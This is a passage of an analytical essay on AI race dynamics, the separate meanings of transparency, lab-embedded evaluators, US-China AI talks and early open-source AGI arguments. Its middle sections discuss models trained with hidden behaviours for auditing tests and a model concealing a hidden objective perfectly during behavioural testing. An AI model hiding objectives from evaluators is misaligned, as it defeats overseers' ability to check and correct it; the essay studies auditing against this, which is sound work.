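$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i) + \exp(mk_j)}.$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a better score produces a win. A state ahead by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if $m$ is 1, 73% if $m$ is 10, and more than 99% if $m$ is 50. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

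Some of the old results survive. States that know nobody's capability are still at least as safe as states that know only their own, and more enmity still means more risk. But whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge now depends on $m$. In the main simulation, with $\mu$ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is the more dangerous of the two only when $m$ is above about 6. Below that, it is safer. (Even above 6 the difference need not be large. At these settings the 2013 formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of 0.49 for both.)

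Two equally capable states show why. In the 2013 model, if they know they are equal, neither takes any precautions at all, because the slightest extra caution hands the race to the other. When luck plays a part, the equilibrium conditions that Emery-Xu and colleagues derive imply that each chooses

$$s = \frac{2}{me},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, that is 0.22 when $m$ is 10 and 0.44 when $m$ is 5, and both states choose total safety once $m$ falls below about 2.2. Cutting corners buys less when the outcome is uncertain. States that know they are far apart also relax as $m$ falls. But a state that can't see its rival never learns that the race is effectively over, so it goes on taking risks for longer.

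In their draft, Emery and colleagues described two possibilities for how decisive the race to build advanced AI is. If developers can get there by scaling up known algorithms, small leads may decide the race, and it would be safer for teams to hide their performance. If many approaches might work and nobody knows which, it is safer for them to show it. In the published version, they concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify and rely instead on how confident the participants sound, which is a shaky measure because participants have reasons to sound confident.

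The answer may also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and its scientists had begun concealing their work. If AI develops in the same way, seeing rivals' progress would make a race safer early on and more dangerous near the end. Bostrom's worry about sharing science and code also concerned the end of a race, though it came from a different argument.

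The other objection is that losers can cause disasters too, which makes races more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of the two states' precautions. Each state then suffers part of the harm from the other's carelessness and gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so both take fewer precautions. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and enmity is 1, giving the loser's precautions as much weight as the winner's halves the equilibrium safety level, unless the states were already at the maximum. The loser also tends to be the weaker state, which has more reason to take risks.

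### Four races from the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with one historical race for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public knowledge.

In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. When the United States learned the real number in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing how many missiles it had.

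The Space Race shows the opposite danger. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly that same October, and the United States, only slightly behind, sped up a satellite programme it had not treated as urgent. But South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and none of its rivals raced to match them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that can see how far behind they are have mostly agreed not to build bombs in return for peaceful nuclear technology.

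These cases make the mechanism easier to believe, but they don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, with only one case for each combination. The missile race and the Space Race involved the same two countries in the same year, so classifying the first as a large, hidden gap and the second as a small, visible one is partly a matter of judgement. The danger in the missile race was also a build-up of arms, whereas in the model a disaster comes from using an unsafe technology.

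The Manhattan Project is a better fit, because some of its physicists feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Learning that a rival is behind makes a race safer only if the rival is still the reason for hurrying.

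### Seeing a rival's precautions

In both models, "public information" means that rivals know each other's capabilities. A team can work out what safety level a sensible rival would choose, but it can't check the rival's actual level, and the teams can't make binding agreements.

This omission matters because, in the 2013 model, the most capable team wins whatever the teams know, so cutting corners on safety adds risk without changing the winner. If every team could be held to total safety, the same team would win with no risk of disaster. With two teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, each team's expected payoff would then be 1/2 instead of 1/6.

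A promise alone isn't enough to secure total safety. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, enmity is 1, and both promise total safety. If the weaker team secretly lowers its safety to just under 0.9, it wins and gets a payoff of almost 0.9 instead of nothing. Both teams know this, so neither can rely on the other's promise unless someone can inspect the other's work and there is some way to enforce the agreement.

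Checking only one side could backfire. If everyone can see that the leader is fully careful while the rival is free to choose its level of safety, the rival knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to win. A fully careful leader is secure only if its lead is at least $e$.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could coordinate more closely to agree on a way out of the equilibrium, and warned that the secrecy their results sometimes favour might destroy the trust such an agreement needs. Emery-Xu and colleagues also leave agreements to later work, saying that information could play a different role if states can base their choices on each other's behaviour. Openness about capabilities and openness about precautions might therefore have opposite effects, since a laboratory may calm the race by hiding how far along it is, but makes it impossible for anyone to agree to slow down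 if it hides its safety practices.

The model also has teams choose their safety level once, though a real laboratory may become more careful as it sees the danger approaching. It ignores the customers a company loses when it has a record of accidents. It also assumes that every team knows its own safety level, $s$. Emery and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume people know what "AI safety" looks like and can aim for it. A laboratory whose system is a black box doesn't know its own safety level precisely, so it can't show the number to a rival even if it wants to.

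### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In 2026 several companies began to let outsiders see some of their precautions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

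Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can object publicly without revealing what it had to remove. Anthropic's agreements with other evaluators give them less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

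Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks from evaluators, who may also work for other companies. METR also keeps the embedded team separate from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. In terms of the race, the arrangement is meant to make $s$ visible while hiding the ingredients of $c$, which is roughly what an agreement between rivals would need.

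Whether a model is safe enough depends on what it can do, so rivals will also learn something about Anthropic's progress from METR's reports. They can already test each other's released models, so they would mostly learn about unreleased ones, which companies have the most reason to keep secret. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters that the companies' intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions.

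In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that evaluators should work inside AI companies because tests just before release come too late. It cites the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which it says arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company monitors every use of the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is working to become an embedded evaluator. Even so, the argument fits the version of the GovAI model in which losing companies can also cause a disaster. If an AI system can do harm during development, a company that never wins the race can still cause the disaster, and inspecting only released products misses part of the danger.

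A company can't learn from its own arrangement whether its rivals are being careful. Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. If that is right, each company can now see some of the other's precautions, but not to the same extent.

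These arrangements don't force a company to meet a particular level of safety. The companies choose their own evaluators, and a critical report could only influence a company through embarrassment or pressure from customers or regulators. METR's reports could at least give each company a reason to believe another's promise, which nobody has in the 2013 model. The reports would be more effective if the companies also agreed how to respond when an evaluator finds that one of them has fallen short.

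### Washington and Beijing

States can see much less of each other's progress. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue about AI, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two governments would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

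Such a channel is meant for use after something has gone wrong. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, Washington would need some way to assure Beijing that it wasn't an attack. The models don't include this kind of openness, since in them a disaster ends the game. It seems valuable whatever the rivals know about each other's progress, but its value depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

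Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said before the leaders met again in November that he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would share safety techniques, the kind of openness Bostrom supported most firmly. It could make precautions easier for both countries without revealing how far ahead either one is, but it also wouldn't show whether either one uses the tests.

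The Chinese account of the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen included promises of more cooperation on AI, but the meeting brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this. Even a written promise would be hard to check, because an observer can't tell from outside whether a commander weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

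Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that a treaty to control AI as an armament was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to talk. That fits the models, in which a leader sure of a wide gap can be careful, but it means the talks depend on American officials believing they are well ahead. If they came to believe that Chinese laboratories were nearly level, the frankness about capabilities that now makes talking easy could lead them to hurry.

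Washington is also trying to keep the gap wide by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and it tightened those restrictions just before the summit. In the models, a wider gap makes the leader safer and greater enmity makes it less safe, and the restrictions may well increase both. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest instead keeping a laggard from racing by sharing technology with it or compensating it for staying out, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons.

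## Can a project have one kind of transparency without the others?

A company can be open about one thing and closed about another. Anthropic, for example, gives METR's evaluators a close view of its precautions but withholds the architecture of its models. Similarly, a project can be transparent in some of the three senses but not others. Each sense can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, and seven of them have at least a rough example.

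### Eight combinations

All three senses come in degrees, so the grid below simplifies them. Internals count as readable if anybody can find out a good deal about what the system computes, even if only the developer's staff can. A project counts as open if outsiders can get the system itself or a full description of it.

| Design understood in advance? | Internals readable? | Open to outsiders? | Example |
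|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An encryption standard chosen in a public competition; among control programs, CSET's simplified autopilot |
| Yes | Yes | No | Formally verified flight software that its maker keeps private; MIRI's 2017 project aimed at this |
| Yes | No | Yes | AIXI, which exists only on paper |
| Yes | No | No | No clear example |
| No | Yes | Yes | Bird and Layzell's oscillator; in part, the image classifier InceptionV1 |
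| No | Yes | No | Claude, in part |
| No | No | Yes | DeepSeek's R1 |
| No | No | No | GPT-3.5 |

It is easy to find projects with one kind of transparency but not another. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1, but nobody can explain most of what its weights do. Anthropic's researchers can interpret some of what happens inside Claude, but outsiders have to rely on what they report. The evolved oscillator circuit is the clearest example, since nobody understood it until people examined the board, and they published what they found.

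GPT-3.5 lacked all three. OpenAI didn't release the weights, and it probably couldn't explain much of what the model computed. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) report in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that two versions that other researchers had tested are no longer available, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the tests. Those versions had differed a good deal. Between March and June 2023, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% on a benchmark that asked whether a number was prime.

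Examples for the top half are harder to find, and most are not AI systems that anyone uses. Engineers have proved that some flight software meets its specification, and manufacturers don't usually publish such software, so it probably counts as a formally specified system built in secret. For advanced AI, the best candidate is MIRI's private search for a new way to build AI, which MIRI says largely failed.

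People who write a system's rules can normally read them afterwards, so builders who understand a design can usually read the result too. The exception is when they understand how a system learns but not what it has learned. AIXI's mathematics explains why it should learn well, but what it learns is how much weight to put on each of a vast number of possible programs, and those programs needn't contain anything that a person would recognise. A company that privately built a practical learner of this kind would fill the empty row, though outsiders might not know about it.

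So none of the three senses guarantees another, but they may still affect one another. People have proposed several ways this could happen, some well supported and others little more than guesses.

### Studying a model from outside

Outsiders can't examine the inside of a model that they don't have. Michaelov and colleagues judge a closed model enough for showing that some behaviour is possible, but never enough for research on a model's internal mechanisms. Open weights are enough for such research only "sometimes". Explaining why a model came to behave in a certain way may also require the training data or the code, which developers often leave out of releases they call "open".

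Closed products are hard to study even for people interested only in behaviour. A chat service may add a hidden prompt, a web search and a filter to the model, so a researcher who gets a strange answer can't tell which part produced it. The company may also change the model without saying so.

Outsiders need access, however, and a company can grant it without publishing anything. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can work with a model's weights and activations can run stronger attacks on it, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it to see what emerges. The paper also argues that auditors should see documentation and internal test results, which help them decide where to look.

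Experiments so far have given mixed results on how much auditors gain by looking inside a model. *AuditBench* (2026) tested tools on models that researchers had given hidden behaviours, such as flattery or always deferring to the user. An AI agent investigated each model with one tool at a time and tried to name the behaviour. Tools that read activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained in one way, but made little difference on another group. Even at their best, they did worse than tools that helped the agent question the model from outside.

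Another experiment was more favorable to inspection. Several teams competed to discover a model's hidden objectives, and those with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had no access to the data. But the teams also differed in what they could see, so the gap can't be attributed to the tools alone.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a system without special access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a system as the minimum access an auditor should have, partly because the answers show how the system actually behaves and partly because the auditor needn't be an expert in its workings. At present, open development seems to help outsiders more by letting them run a model freely than by letting them examine its internals.

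### Checking what a developer claims

Inspection can also support openness by giving outsiders a reason to believe what a developer tells them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop in April 2019. They wanted developers to make *verifiable claims*, falsifiable statements that evidence can make more or less likely. These claims were meant for several audiences, including regulators who might need to trace the cause of an accident and developers who might want to know whether their competitors were cutting corners, which no team can find out in the race models.

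Some of their proposals concern institutions, such as outside auditors and rewards for people who report flaws, and others concern hardware, such as precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. Their software proposals include interpretability. They expected it to become a key part of audits in areas where a system can harm people, and thought developers might one day be unable to use AI for some purposes unless auditors understood its behavior well enough.

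Brundage and colleagues also described how explanations could mislead. A good explanation has to make sense to the person who receives it and be faithful to what the model does. Faithfulness is hard to check, because anyone who already knew how the model would behave in every circumstance wouldn't need the explanation. A developer could therefore win undeserved trust with clear but misleading explanations. Brundage and colleagues were describing what inspection could do, and did not report a case in which a laboratory had used it to convince a rival or a regulator.

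The argument has become more pressing since, because laws and official guidelines now ask about properties that may leave no trace in behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, give the reason. Suppose that a model has a hidden objective and conceals it perfectly during testing. Its test record is then the same as that of a model with no such objective. Let $H$ stand for "the model has a hidden objective". By Bayes' rule, the test record changes the odds like this:

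$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid H)}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{not } H)}$$

If a model with a hidden objective is as likely to pass every test as a model without one, passing the tests is not evidence either way. A regulator who initially thought there was a 5% chance that the model had a hidden objective should still put the chance at 5% after a thousand clean tests.

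Evidence from inside the model could be more informative. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught at least 95% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If those rates applied to the regulator's question, a clean reading would lower the 5% to about 0.3%. But the researchers who tested the probes measured those rates on examples where they already knew which answers were deceptive, and a model might have a hidden objective without giving a deceptive answer during the inspection. Seth and Sankarapu think interpretability isn't yet mature enough to settle such questions alone.

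The argument is weaker for models that are bad at hiding, since their behaviour will sometimes give them away. It also doesn't apply to many ordinary claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often sufficient for claims about bias, or about whether a model can do a particular thing.

They also compared the evidence that laws and guidelines seem to assume with the access that independent evaluators usually have. In all seven of their main cases, at least some claims needed more access than evaluators had, and the gap was widest for California's SB 53. They relied partly on their own reading of each text and used the access that was routine in 2024 and 2025 as their standard. METR's current employee-level access at Anthropic goes further, though not having the architecture may limit what METR can inspect.

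*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes making this sort of arrangement normal, with auditors who use confidential information to check companies' claims about safety and security. A reader who distrusts the company would then have to trust the auditor, which is easier if the auditor doesn't depend on the company for future work.

Some claims about an AI project can be checked without understanding its models. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways countries might check that others are keeping an agreement to stop certain AI research. They include whistleblowers, search warrants, spying and reviews of training code, though he warns that some aren't ready for use. These methods would show what research a laboratory is doing, but not how its finished model will behave.

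### Clear designs are easier to copy

The senses of transparency can also conflict. A design that its builders understand may be easier for rivals to copy, because the builders can write down what matters. Shannon's idea for computer chess reached Deep Blue's builders this way. Krakovna's point that a paper alone often isn't enough to reproduce a neural network gives the argument some indirect support.

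Anyone who has a model's weights can copy it without understanding how it works. So for a developer worried about rivals, the main danger with a legible design is describing it, while the main danger with an opaque model is releasing it.

This is an argument rather than an empirical finding, and it's hard to test without advanced AI that people can understand. If it is right, it creates a problem for anyone who shares MIRI's hopes. The project that best understood its own system would have the strongest reason to hide that understanding, and outsiders would find it hardest to check that it was real.

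### Does building in the open change what gets built?

Bostrom briefly considered whether openness might affect a project's design. He mentioned the "coral reef" approach of many open-source projects, in which a large number of people each add a little to what is already there. Such a project may keep making small improvements and never find a much better design that would have required starting again. On the other hand, he thought an open project might end up more modular than one built by a single team, because people who work in separate groups need clear boundaries between their parts.

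These effects matter for legibility of design. Engineers can understand a modular system piece by piece, but a system built up through gradual additions may be more like the tangled programs that artificial evolution produces.

Bostrom presented this as speculation. He didn't know which effect would be stronger, or whether either would help with the control problem, so he gave the point little weight. His source for the coral reef was a study that included a field experiment in computational biology. The idea also fits today's language models poorly, because the structure people find hard to understand comes from training, not from how programmers divide up the code.

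### Would outsiders help safety more than capability?

Bostrom's argument about outside scrutiny is more substantial. A possible objection to secrecy is that outside experts can't make a system safer if they can't see it. Bostrom replied that they can't make it more powerful either. At first glance the two effects cancel out, and openness only speeds everything up.

Openness helps safety more than capability only if outsiders put a larger share of their effort into safety than insiders do. Suppose a laboratory has 90 people working on capability and 10 on safety. If publishing attracts 20 outsiders who split the same way, safety still gets 10% of the effort. If half of them work on safety, safety's share rises to about 17%.

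Bostrom expected something like this because outsiders may correct a team's wishful thinking about safety and may be more willing to work on it. He compared these outsiders to the epidemiologists who were then arguing with flu researchers about experiments that make viruses spread more easily. The epidemiologists knew the subject but weren't doing the experiments.

He replies to both reasons in his notes. Volunteers may prefer capability work because it shows off their skill better or is more fun. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many scattered people, in which case a crowd of newcomers would speed up capability more than safety.

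Bostrom introduced the whole argument as something that "one might speculate", and nobody seems to have measured how outsiders divide their effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that open weights let more people test a model for vulnerabilities but also let more people build on it. Bostrom began with this same link between the two. His advice to let outsiders work on safety without revealing too much else is sensible whether or not the two can be separated.

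### Does publishing a system expose its flaws?

The argument about scrutiny assumes that outsiders who can see a system will find its flaws. Computer security has the longest experience with this kind of scrutiny, and *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) asks what AI researchers can learn from it.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Most security experts now agree. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a system makes an attacker's job harder, since the attacker has to work out how it functions. But designers who rely on this tend to feel safer than they are, and people who would have reported a flaw can't see it. Programmers who favor openness say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that bugs are easier to find and fix when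 many people can examine the code.

NIST, the American standards agency, chooses encryption standards through competitions. Every entrant has to publish a full description, and NIST then invites everyone to attack the entries. Researchers who broke an encryption method called SIDH found that their attack also worked on SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. It was much better to learn this before banks and governments depended on SIKE.

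Another example shows the harm publication can do. For years companies and governments released "anonymised" data, including census records and Netflix viewing histories, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Some researchers doubted this, but little changed until others identified people from the published data. Nobody could take back the data, but organisations became more careful, and the discovery contributed to work on differential privacy, which limits mathematically what a published result can reveal about any one person.

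This supports the claim that publishing a system can lead people to its flaws, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Hall and colleagues argue from their field's experience, much of which they describe as folklore, and they don't compare how many flaws people find in published and secret systems. Such a comparison would be difficult because companies can repair a secret system quietly. Hall and colleagues also pass on the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that openness helps only if people study the code and the developers fix it promptly. Few users of open-source software have much reason to read its code.

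The lesson carries over to AI only in part. Entrants in NIST's competitions publish designs that people wrote and others can follow, so a critic can compare what a design does with what it is meant to do. Someone who downloads R1 gets billions of numbers. They can try thousands of requests and will no doubt find some bad behaviour, but they can't read the weights and conclude that nothing worse remains. Outside scrutiny is most useful when people can understand what they are examining, so openness of development probably does more for safety when a project also has one of the other two kinds of transparency.

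The same difficulty limits what a developer can honestly disclose. Security engineers write a threat model, listing which attacks a system should withstand and which it won't. Hall and colleagues want AI developers to describe the limits of their systems so completely that anyone who thinks of a new danger can look up whether the system is meant to handle it. They admit that this will take time. A laboratory that doesn't understand its model can list the failures it has tested for, but it can't say under what conditions the model stops being safe.

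Developers don't always welcome scrutiny either. Many AI companies' terms of service discourage the research needed to find flaws, and some researchers have had to remove findings from their papers at a company's request. Security researchers once faced the same hostility. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that even companies that release weights have little incentive to be open about how they manage risks.

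Finally, a flaw in a model may be much harder to repair than a flaw in ordinary software. For this reason, Sam Marks, an AI researcher, has suggested that biosecurity may be a better comparison than computer security. In computer security, someone who discovers a flaw usually tells the company privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes. This could also work for a closed model, because the company runs every copy. With open weights, the developer can't repair the copies other people hold, so telling the developer first does much less to protect anyone.

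## Where did writers run the meanings together?

People who favour open development have good reason to want the other kinds of transparency too, because outsiders can scrutinise a system best when they understand it. They can want several kinds without confusing them. A confused argument would go like this: a laboratory has published its code, so its system is transparent; people can check a transparent system for hidden goals; therefore people can check this system for hidden goals. Both premises sound plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "transparent" means in the first that outsiders have the code and in the second that someone can find out what the trained model computes.

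A reader can make the same substitution in real texts. If the argument then fails, the author has slipped from one sense to another. If it holds because the author wanted two things and gave a reason for each, the author combined the senses deliberately. Some authors also use the word in different senses in different passages, which is harmless because they never reason from one sense to the other. Advocates of open-source general AI are good candidates for a slip because they relied so heavily on the word.

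### Developers as humanity's agents

Bill Hibbard, who wrote open-source visualisation software at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, began *Open Source AI* (2008) with the transparency of people. Modern societies depend on experts who act for others, such as elected officials and company directors, but who may serve their own interests instead. Transparency guards against this by letting the people they act for know the experts' "decisions and circumstances". Hibbard argued that whoever designs or pays for superhuman AI acts for all of humanity, whether they like it or not, and will be strongly tempted to abuse the position. He concluded that law and public opinion should demand transparency from them, "which includes an open source design for AI".

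In that last clause, Hibbard moves from letting the public see the developers' conduct to letting it see a machine's design. Both belong to openness of development, but a company could disclose one without the other. It could publish all its code without explaining why its directors chose the goals the code serves. Hibbard's argument needs a further premise, perhaps that the design of such a powerful machine is its makers' most important decision. That premise is plausible and repairs the argument, so Hibbard left out a step but didn't confuse openness with either of the other two senses.

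Hibbard also wanted many people to search the design for errors. Yudkowsky hoped someone could prove that an AI would stay friendly to humans as it improved itself. Shane Legg, another AI researcher, had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to prove what it would intend. Hibbard replied that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so a proof about intentions has the same problem. He thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even if a proof were possible, he argued, mathematicians often make mistakes in proofs, and outsiders could check the proof and whether the design met its conditions.

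Hibbard's argument works only if outsiders can follow the design. He could fairly assume they would for any system that someone might try to prove things about, but the training code of a neural network shows only how to produce the network, not how the trained network works. He doesn't use the word "transparency" anywhere in this argument, so he can't have reached the conclusion by shifting its meaning. He made an assumption about how people would build AI, and it turned out to be wrong for the most capable systems.

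He soon gave up part of that assumption. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard imagined a company called Omniscience whose AI talks to everybody through a personal electronic companion and learns a detailed model of human society. Asking people to understand this model, he wrote, would be like asking them to take the square roots of billion-digit numbers in their heads. People couldn't have designed the model either, so they couldn't build in detailed safeguards like those engineers had put into Google's self-driving car. The company's chief executive gives up trying to understand the model and tells it to maximise profits. The same book argues that developers should be transparent about their efforts. The two claims are consistent if the public is meant to learn what the chief executive told the machine to do, which people can understand even if they can't understand its model.

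Hibbard's case against secrecy also concerned people, and it did not depend on anyone being able to understand the AI's internal workings. Critics compared AI with nuclear weapons, where keeping the details secret has arguably helped. He replied that an elite with nuclear weapons has reasons not to use them, since doing so would destroy productive capacity and the elite's own legitimacy, while an elite that used AI selfishly would only become more powerful. Malicious people might also use an open design, but he expected well-meaning people to build better AI first and use it to stop them.

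### Uses and workings

In 2016 Hibbard, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the roboticist David Hanson and two others launched a petition. The accompanying article by Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), called for transparency about "what AI is used for and how it works", and argued for each separately.

Knowledge of how AI works would go mainly to computer scientists. Experimental systems had already reached their goals in ways that broke their designers' unstated assumptions, and hackers might damage other systems. Experts around the world could look for such weaknesses and propose fixes, as programmers do for Linux. Everyone would learn what AI is used for. Internet companies were already using AI to persuade people to buy things and support candidates, and a machine that conversed like a human could do so subtly, even through peer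 pressure. People who knew this could resist it, and people who learned of military uses might press for treaties like those against biological and chemical weapons.

Both arguments still work when "transparency" is replaced with the longer phrases, so the combination of meanings is deliberate. However, it made the petition harder to sign for anyone who would gladly have made companies reveal what they use AI for but feared that reckless people would copy published code.

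The argument about weaknesses holds less well for systems that learn. Publishing Bird and Layzell's evolutionary algorithm would not have explained how their oscillator worked. Goertzel and colleagues wrote of "how it works" as if the makers already knew and only had to share it.

The petition ran the two meanings together in one passage, which it introduced as more speculative. The hope was that transparency would calm irrational fear of AI, since the more transparent AI is, the less it belongs to the frightening unknown. Here "transparent" has to mean that people understand AI, but the petition asked developers to publish it, and publishing a neural network doesn't make people understand it. The petition's other arguments don't depend on this one.

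Some readers objected that open source would show dangerous people how to build dangerous AI. The blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) had quoted an interview in which Sam Altman said that everyone would be able to use OpenAI's work, and Elon Musk conceded that his team had debated whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Openness there meant that anyone could use the technology. Hibbard cared more about who could watch the people using it, and in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) he asked how anyone would know that "Dr. Good" was good.

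He then linked the two halves of the petition. Volkswagen had lied about what its emissions software did, and trade secrecy protected the lie. Likewise, a company's statement about what its AI is for is of little use if nobody can compare it with the AI. This is the best reason any of these writers gave for demanding both things together, but the Volkswagen example fits trained models poorly. Programmers wrote Volkswagen's software, so a reader of the code could find the instructions that contradicted the company. To catch a company lying about a trained model, outsiders might need transparency of internals, which published code doesn't provide.

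In a 2024 Marketplace interview, *The hidden meanings of the AI industry’s favorite words*, the journalist Karen Hao said that AI code records that a system has processed some data but doesn't show what it learned or how it makes decisions. She also said that companies exploited the double meaning of transparency. When people asked for it, the companies took this to mean publishing data and code, declared that impossible, and so avoided explaining their systems. Musk, by contrast, promised to publish Twitter's code when he was buying the company, though most people can't read code. Such shifts in meaning would have real consequences, but Hao was recalling arguments she had heard around 2021 and gave no examples that anyone could check. The arguments also came from companies rather than from people writing about safety.

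Four days after Hibbard's defence, Goertzel published his own, *Transparent AGI* (2016), in which "transparent" means open-source throughout. He expected an open project to produce a sturdier and more beneficial AI, because more varied people would work on it and commercial goals wouldn't narrow their attention. He thought the case for openness depended on what it takes to build general AI. If it takes one simple trick that gives its discoverer an enormous advantage, he saw a reasonable argument for letting a trusted group keep the trick secret. But if general AI grows over years out of many different components, he thought the secrets would leak anyway and a large community would have more to contribute. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument.

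The substitution doesn't change Goertzel's reasoning, because he uses the word in the same sense throughout. But his case for openness is strongest for a large system made of many different components, which may well be the hardest kind for people to understand. Anyone who took his title to promise an AI whose thinking people could follow would have misread him.

### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference that year, use "transparency" in three of their 23 items. One calls for a culture of transparency among researchers and developers. Under "failure transparency", people should be able to find out why an AI caused harm. Under "judicial transparency", an AI involved in a court's decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Each item is clear enough about what should be visible,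 and none relies on another, so using the same word for all three does no harm.

In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) thought the last two much too narrow. He wanted the purpose and means of every advanced system made public, and refused to sign a list of principles that didn't require this. Part of his reasoning was that the principles ask AI to conform to human values, but people disagree about values, so without transparency the public has to trust a technological elite to settle the disagreement fairly. This is a coherent argument for openness about goals.

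His other reason is weaker. He wrote that many actions of advanced AI would be "too complex and subtle for people to perceive", so people could learn how it affected them only if they knew its purpose and means. Knowing the purpose would help, since someone who learns that advertisers pay for a chatty companion can be on guard without understanding its technique. Knowing the means helps only if "means" includes how the system influences a particular person, and Hibbard argued in his own book that no one could understand the model of society behind that influence. A developer could publish the algorithm without showing the public how this influence works. Here Hibbard comes closest to confusing openness with transparency of internals.

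The same difficulty affects his answer to the worry about misuse. He quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, who said that data protects a company's lead, while a better algorithm gives it an advantage of only a year or so. He concluded that publishing algorithms would help bad people very little. He added that governments could find secret projects by their use of processors, bandwidth and electricity, and by their need to interact with the world to learn. But if a system's abilities come mostly from its data, as this argument assumes, the public would also learn little from the algorithm about what the system will do.

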